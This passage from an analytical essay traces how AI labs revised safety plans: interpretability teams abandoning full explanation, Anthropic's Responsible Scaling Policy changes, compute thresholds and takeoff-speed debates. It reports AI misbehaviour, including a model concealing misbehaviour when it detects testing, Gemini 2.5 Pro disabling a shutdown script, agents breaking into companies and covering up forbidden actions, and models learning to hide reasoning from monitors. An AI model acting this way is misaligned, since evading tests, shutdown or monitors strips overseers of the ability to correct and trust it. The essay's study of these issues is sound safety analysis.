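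Smith and colleagues didn't think their result justified a change of direction by itself, but other groups had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour. These results were less independent than they look, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the five people who wrote the Kantamneni paper, also worked on the DeepMind study. However, both had already put work into autoencoders and had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

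A more serious weakness is that the prediction may have been a poor test. Smith and colleagues were later unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task, since "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. If a perfect autoencoder would often lose too, the loss is weak evidence of how good the existing ones are. It is better evidence that researchers were putting too much effort into autoencoders. A tool about to transform the field should have had clear successes on important tasks after more than a year of heavy investment, but autoencoders had few.

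### DeepMind gives up on a complete explanation

DeepMind's team made autoencoders a lower priority that March. By July Nanda, who runs the team, had also stopped hoping to explain models completely, according to the notes to his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. The notes suggest that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, should help people get by if other methods cover what is missed.

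In December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would now judge its work by "proxy tasks", tests on today's models meant to track progress toward a goal for future ones. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in a powerful AI, researchers might give a current model a secret aim and see whether colleagues who don't know it can find it. The team advised researchers to try the simplest methods first. It said that those just following their curiosity should stop after about two weeks and look for a task that shows they have learned something.

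Their main example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests because it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern of activations associated with being in a test and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. They found the best pattern by comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

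The Sonnet example supported the old threat model but weakened the case for the old research agenda. The model's behaviour in tests was misleading, as interpretability researchers had feared, but they could correct for this without fully explaining the model.

In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

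### Anthropic follows a year later

In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was also moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team would give more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change had been under way for a year. It doesn't independently confirm DeepMind's decision, because Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 had helped persuade Nanda's team and Lindsey had commented on a draft of their announcement.

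Anthropic also had more pressing reasons than DeepMind had given in 2025. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to find out what they had been "thinking" at the time.

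By then Anthropic had a promising alternative to the sparse autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model. The first describes an activation in ordinary words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the three lead authors, had reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders a year earlier.

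Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, points out that the method can also mislead, because the first model can invent thoughts and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out invented thoughts, just as it didn't prove that sparse autoencoders were useful. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, and ran a test in which AI agents with the new tool did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

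### Why these teams could change course

Measurable tasks probably mattered most in this shift. DeepMind's team felt that it had learned little in the first six months after the paper that popularized autoencoders, because producing more accurate copies of a model's activations didn't show whether autoencoders would work. The team learned much more once it chose a task at which they could fail and stated its prediction.

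Having other methods also helped the teams move on. DeepMind's team had linear probes and steering, and Anthropic's had a way to translate activations into text. A team whose only tool had failed could reasonably have kept trying to fix it.

The belief that AGI might arrive soon made the change more urgent, though it might have happened anyway. Nanda and colleagues thought AGI might be only two to five years away and especially valued work that would be useful by then. But they said they would want quick feedback from experiments even if AGI were 20 years away.

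At the two railroads in Barr and colleagues' study, the big change in beliefs came with a new leader, but at DeepMind the researchers who had built the autoencoders reported the failure themselves. Nanda and colleagues admitted to a bias toward "fancy" methods and to significant mistakes in how they measured progress. They say Google gives them a lot of autonomy and that they didn't make the change to prove their usefulness to it. Outsiders can't check this, but a team with secure funding can publish a failure more easily than one whose next grant depends on success.

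The teams also didn't have to give up their skills, because the new agenda still relied on people who could look inside a model and investigate strange behaviour. Polaroid's senior managers, by contrast, thought a camera without film would leave the company with nothing to sell. Nanda and colleagues advised researchers to choose problems that suit these strengths. This is sensible, but it means researchers' skills still limit what they work on. A proxy task can show whether one interpretability method is better than another, but not whether the team should be doing interpretability.

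Both teams kept the threat model but revised their theory of change, in which fully explaining an AI model had been the route to safety. The evidence was good for making autoencoders a lower priority but weaker for giving up on a complete explanation, because the failure of one tool doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

### The case for a complete explanation

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of explaining whole models. It compares this to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong instead of printing out a few values at a time. It also argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it easier to tell whether the method will work on a very different AI.

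The defense also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI trained the models containing these circuits specially to be easy to interpret. Every existing method also still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. The next target is a full explanation of a model like GPT-1.

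One commenter replied that full human understanding of an AI is probably impossible, because being sure of even one answer about a model would require ruling out anything elsewhere in the model that could change that answer. A less demanding goal might be achievable, but it isn't clear how that would differ from pragmatic work.

Probably the best reason to continue came from another commenter. If developers reward a model for looking harmless to a monitor, it may learn to hide its reasoning from the monitor without becoming harmless. This should worry anyone who takes the original threat model seriously, because a model that can fool behavioural tests might learn to fool a probe as well. Developers who understood why the model misbehaved could try to fix the cause instead.

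Newer evidence also suggests that networks are less tangled than people thought. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the early examples of superposition, including one that Cammarata had helped to find. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the signals have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate signals. If this is right, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to untangle something that was already mostly untangled, and the failure of those autoencoders is weak evidence about whether people can read a network directly.

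The 90% figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't explain how billions of connections work together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied connections that seem meaningful but are useless or even harmful to the model's performance in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They work at Anthropic, so the company hadn't abandoned this kind of research. Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

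Nanda and colleagues argued that one more researcher would do more good in pragmatic work, at a time when they thought most of the field preferred basic science. They did not say that everyone should stop looking for complete explanations. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Anthropic's team has also moved toward pragmatic work.

### Whether tests on current models mean much

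A 2026 argument known as the projection problem casts doubt on proxy tasks in general. According to this argument, research agendas designed for superintelligence lose much of their meaning when researchers apply them to current models. A lasting plan to deceive people requires stable goals, but slightly rewording a prompt can change a language model's behaviour. When a model given conflicting instructions reasons its way to some action, researchers may mistake a gap in its training for a hidden aim. Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown is an example.

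The argument's description of current models soon looked out of date, because large groups of agents coordinated that summer to cheat and break into other companies. Anthropic has also been investigating actual attacks on real people and systems. But an agent can carry out a long, coordinated attack without a lasting aim of its own, so investigators still have to find out why it acted as it did.

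*The projection problem* also warns that research meant to prevent extinction can turn into ordinary product safety. Companies need monitoring and testing to sell their models, so they have a reason to pay for this work anyway. If charities paid to make self-driving cars safer, the main effect might be faster adoption. Anthropic would want monitors that catch Claude misbehaving even if nobody there worried about superintelligence. Those monitors may help against a more dangerous AI, but only if they keep working as models change.

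Nanda and colleagues recognize this risk, so they ask whether success at a task would make them more confident about future systems. A lie detector, for example, could get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. For now, researchers must mostly rely on judgment, though with each new model they can check whether tools built for the last one still work. The problem is larger for researchers who want a complete explanation of a model, because even if they fully understood GPT-1, it is much less like a superintelligence than today's Claude or Gemini.

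## What happens when a threat model is written down as a threshold

The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic could change course by publishing a post, because few people outside the field had relied on their plans. A company has less freedom once it has promised to act when its models reach a stated level of ability. METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measurements, introduced the idea of such promises in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a safety policy of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them used capability thresholds, levels of AI ability set in advance that require stricter safeguards.

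### From a fear to a rule

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows how a company turns a threat model into a rule. The company feared that a model could supply the expertise most amateurs lack. It set the threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. It also listed the safeguards it would need by the time a model reached that threshold, including classifiers (smaller AI models that block dangerous questions and answers) and better protection of the model's weights against theft. After that, each time Anthropic trained a more capable model, someone had to decide whether the threshold's wording applied to it.

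This decision is hard because the people who write a threshold haven't seen the systems it will cover. Language models were essentially chat windows when Anthropic wrote its first policy, and within three years they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions by themselves (Anthropic, 2026). The testers' baseline also matters. If they compare each model only with the one before it, the extra help may look small every time, and the company could pass the level it feared through the kind of drift Johnson described at the menswear chain. OpenAI guards against this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For the most advanced weapons, Anthropic now uses as its baseline a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

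A threshold has one advantage over most of the beliefs in the dispute about MIRI and GPT-4, because the company states in advance what evidence would make it act. But it commits the company to a decision without recording a probability, so nobody can tell from it how much a test result should change the company's mind.

### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

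One of the original thresholds concerned a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had been trying to set some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that this ability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog cites no experiment or incident, so an outsider can't tell what changed the company's mind. In the October 2024 revision Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research, because such AI might improve faster than anyone could assess it.

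By then Anthropic had also broken its own rules in small ways, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its page about the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In one area it hadn't designed its tests with the promised safety margin, which was meant to give warning while models were still well short of a threshold. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by allowing six months between rounds and dropping the fixed margin, because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Both changes were sensible, but they loosened the rule, and a long series of such changes can leave a rule that constrains very little.

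In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that these safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the classifiers, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger.

The threshold for automated AI research changed most often.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
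|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that does all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of AI's overall capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
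| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to more acceleration |

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, but the two readings set very different thresholds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra uses a simple model in which half of AI progress comes from more training compute and half from better algorithms, and finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If AI doubles what researchers get done, algorithms improve √2, or 1.41, times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + 1.41) / 2, or 1.21. To double overall progress with no extra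 compute, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, which takes 3², or 9, times the labour. Under one reading, Anthropic would cross the threshold when AI doubled its researchers' output, and under the other, only when AI multiplied that output by about nine.

In the July change, Anthropic also decided not to count cases where AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same because other sources of progress are drying up. This fits the danger Anthropic had in mind, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. But a company could then depend almost entirely on AI for its research without meeting this part of the definition. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

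### Anthropic's audit of its own policy

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic assessed how well the old policy had achieved what the company hoped for.

Anthropic thought the policy had made it build better safeguards. The company had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard, and the standard had proved affordable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like the policy, because the work needed help from people in many departments who had other priorities. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

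Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. This mostly failed, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either.

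A good test stops working when harmless models pass it almost as often as dangerous ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a model that could help an amateur build a weapon passes a knowledge test 99% of the time. If harmless models pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 9.9 (the likelihood ratio). Once harmless models know enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Anthropic tried to get better evidence by supporting a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

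Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure they were necessary. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. Anthropic had good reason to give up this core assumption of its theory of change, because it had tried for months to find the line and failed.

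Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected. It found that officials now prioritized competitiveness and growth, and that safety had little support at the federal level in the United States. The safeguards for more capable models looked too demanding for one company to meet alone. According to the research organization RAND, security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

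### Giving up the promise to pause

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it couldn't commit to following them alone.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the old promise already had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Until 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match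 them. It now starts from weaker ones, and promises to delay in order to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or if every close rival has strong safeguards of its own. It also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could halt the business. Karnofsky added that a target motivates people only if they can reach it. Staff had worked hard to make the classifiers difficult to evade because they could see how to do it. But he thought the security that the old policy implied for later models could not be ready in time unless Anthropic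 paused, possibly for years, or restricted its products so severely that the effect would be similar.

Critics answered that competition had driven the change and that Anthropic was describing surrender as learning. One pointed out that a cautious developer stops being cautious when it speeds up to match a reckless one. Others noted that people who defended the change stood to become very rich when Anthropic went public.

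Anthropic and its critics agree more than they seem to. Anthropic's new policy said a "collective action problem" had driven the change, which admits that competition mattered. Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the policy's design, and said the bleak outlook for regulation was already known by then. But competition wasn't new either. Anthropic had provided for reckless rivals in 2023, and in 2026 it conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, hadn't yet arisen. Since 2023 it had learned how ambiguous the tests were and how much the later safeguards would cost.

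Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. A company that only wanted to keep selling would keep its inexpensive promises and drop the expensive ones, but so would a company that sincerely believed the expensive ones did little for safety, so this pattern is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's behaviour on the collective problem is better evidence. If only regulation can solve that problem, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. They also listed inexpensive promises it could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

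Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they preferred an open admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their view is reasonable, but people had relied on the promise. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, though he wished the first version hadn't so strongly suggested a unilateral commitment.

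Anthropic kept its account of how AI could cause a catastrophe but changed its account of what would prevent one, from safeguards it could promise by itself to safeguards the whole industry would need to adopt.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the danger from its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first report and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

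By the second report, in August, Anthropic's own tests had become less useful because its models had mastered the best tests of research tasks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

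METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

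The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. A threshold encourages this kind of reporting because so much depends on which side of it a company is on. An estimate with a range would have been more useful for judging how close the danger was.

METR published a fuller study of the acceleration on the same day, November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public measurement, which combines many benchmarks, gave a factor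 of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

These figures can't show whether progress was just above or just below double its old rate. METR had stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it removed information that could speed up other developers. Speeding them up is a real danger if the threat model is right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

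*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team hadn't expected the acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

At the start of November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought after reading the findings that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The July wording allowed this, since either an observed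 or an expected doubling counts. METR's study came out five days before the announcement and may have prompted it, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

So Anthropic met the threshold less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Under the old policy, a similar threshold would have required the level of security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic couldn't reach in time without pausing. The new policy requires the company to work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. If the company redacts a significant part of a Risk Report, it must also submit the report to outside reviewers.

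A critic can say that Anthropic removed the requirement to stop just before it would have needed it. Karnofsky's side can say that Anthropic announced crossing the threshold only because it no longer had to stop. Anthropic made the announcement based on expectations, before it was certain, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's explanation. The August wording is evidence against it, because Anthropic described its progress in the less alarming way even after the penalty for crossing the threshold had become much smaller.

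### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose to track

OpenAI and DeepMind have also revised their lists of dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Such levels help only if models improve slowly enough for someone to test them before they reach one, which fits OpenAI's expectation of gradual progress.

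The table compares OpenAI's second version and DeepMind's third, as METR described them in December 2025, with Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Dropped in 2026 | Dropped in 2025 | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Dropped in 2026 | Tracked | Tracked |
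| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Misaligned AI | Added in 2026 | No separate category | Tracked |
| Manipulation of people | Not tracked | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

OpenAI and DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation within a few months. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category for persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI limited its main categories to dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It removed persuasion and planned to handle it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That September DeepMind added harmful manipulation, the risk that someone could use a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. No change in AI that summer would explain both decisions. The companies seem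 to have disagreed more about which harms belong in a policy on catastrophes than about what models could do.

A company's list of thresholds is an incomplete guide to its threat model. Anthropic didn't explain why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, though cyberattacks had never been a full category. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought these threats likely to cause a catastrophe. But the cybersecurity project it announced in April 2026 shows that it was worried about cyberattacks and acted on them outside its policy, which still had no threshold for them in July.

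Anthropic's new category for misalignment covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to important systems, such as a model that helps train and test its own successors. The threshold depends partly on how people use a model, so a model could cross it without becoming more capable if people started using it differently.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is expensive, so lawmakers looked for a simple way to decide which models need testing. They chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This works only if the most dangerous models are the ones that took the most compute to train.

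The assumption was reasonable when governments adopted it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and riskier, and that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts. The companies that supply the computers can help verify the amount without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the tests. The same paper calls compute an imperfect proxy, since some large models are harmless and some small ones might be harmful.

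Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, defended using thresholds to decide which models regulators test. Regulators would test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that proved dangerous. Without a threshold, they would have to test every new model, which few start-ups could afford. The article acknowledged that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might weaken the link between training compute and ability, and suggested counting other kinds of compute or including any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

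*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use a compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ operations for most models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The US government also used a threshold of 10²⁶ in its AI export rules, which it withdrew in 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold, but the state adopted one of 10²⁶ a year later in SB 53. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

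A fixed number becomes less suitable as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. On that estimate, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations is:

compute needed = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
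|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

After about 15 months, matching a model that just met the American threshold would take less compute than the European threshold. This depends on how fast efficiency improves: at only threefold a year, matching that model after two years would still take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the European threshold. At either rate, if a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is dangerous enough to need tests, a law with that threshold will soon miss others that are just as dangerous.

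The original case for compute thresholds was that they would catch a dangerous ability when it first appeared. Efficiency gains alone don't refute this, because developers could use each gain to build something more capable with as much compute or more, keeping the most capable models above the line. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that were more capable than any earlier model, so a line at 10²⁶ missed some of the models it was meant to catch. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute went into training the Claude models.

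Kaplan also wrote that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use large amounts of it on experiments, including those that lead to more efficient algorithms, and a limit on a single training run doesn't cover these experiments. A limit on all the compute a company uses might still slow it down, even if the size of its final training run is a poor predictor of how dangerous the resulting model is. Evidence against the existing thresholds is therefore only weak evidence against limiting compute in general.

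Lawmakers could lower the threshold. MIRI's draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², partly to allow for better algorithms. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, even that hundredfold margin below 10²⁶ would last only about two and a half years, unless the agreement also stopped efficiency research. A lower threshold would also cover far more developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028 even if nobody lowers it. If regulators keep lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains, they will lose the advantage of sparing small companies. They could instead include any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, but they would then need reliable tests of capabilities, which Anthropic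 struggled to find for biology.

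## How OpenAI came to expect gradual progress

Testing each new model against a threshold works only if AI doesn't leap past several thresholds at once. In March 2025 OpenAI said that it had once expected such a leap but no longer did, and concluded that releasing its models helps make AI safe. OpenAI earns its money from those models, so it had a motive to reach that conclusion whether or not it was true.

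### The case for a sudden jump

On the older view, AI would go from weak to world-changing in one short burst. Yudkowsky defended this in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its most careful form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both started from the idea that an AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, and that each improvement would help it find the next. Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

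rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Human researchers supply most of the effort at first. Later the AI supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the AI's ability. The AI's progress from then on depends on recalcitrance. The table shows an AI whose ability starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 per year.

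| Years elapsed | Recalcitrance rises with ability | Recalcitrance stays the same | Recalcitrance falls as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

In the last column, ability would become infinite after exactly one year, so a real system would hit physical limits first.

Biology made a steep rise in AI ability seem plausible. Human brains resemble those of other apes and are only about three times the size, yet only humans have built rockets, so a modest change in an AI's design might bring an enormous gain. The gap between a struggling student and a great physicist looks wide to people but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice, and an AI might cross it in days. Bostrom thought AI was more likely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to a few years than over decades. The first project to reach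 superintelligence might then overpower the rest of the world before anyone had learned much from a slightly weaker system.

### The case for gradual progress

Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead. Economies grow through many small innovations at different firms, which copy one another and trade for what they lack. He expected AI to improve in the same way. He also thought a capable system would need both a clever design and a huge amount of knowledge.

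Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, published an influential case for "slow takeoff" in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to change the economy. He also responded to the argument that AI could leap ahead suddenly, as humans did over apes. Evolution wasn't selecting apes for the ability to invent technology, so that ability could appear quite suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI developers select for useful abilities all along because they can sell them.

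In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel examined how much the classic arguments for AI catastrophe depended on a sudden jump in abilities. If abilities arrive gradually, weaker systems should show milder versions of the same failures, and people will have time to fix them. Developers also give a system its goals and its abilities through the same training, so they would probably notice badly wrong goals before the system became very capable. Garfinkel thought the classic arguments justified less confidence in disaster than people had drawn from them, though he didn't conclude that AI was safe.

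### Smooth progress can be very fast

None of the three columns in the table contains a jump, not even the last, in which ability grows tenfold in about the final month before the 0.99-year mark. A continuous curve can therefore be steep, although people often say "continuous" when they mean "slow", or the reverse.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as a future in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" can mislead, because even this growth would be much faster than today's. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy currently grows by about 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years.

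### What OpenAI announced

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. Developers who expect this can only practise for that moment, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI cited its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. In this "continuous" world, it wrote, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

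OpenAI had changed its mind at least two years before its 2025 statement. In a 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it already called the first AGI a point on a continuum and preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one. But it also warned that the final stages would probably go quickly even if the transition started slowly, and said it was becoming more cautious as AGI came closer. The 2025 statement left out the warning about the final stages. OpenAI gave no date for its change of view, and the only evidence it mentioned was that models had steadily become more useful.

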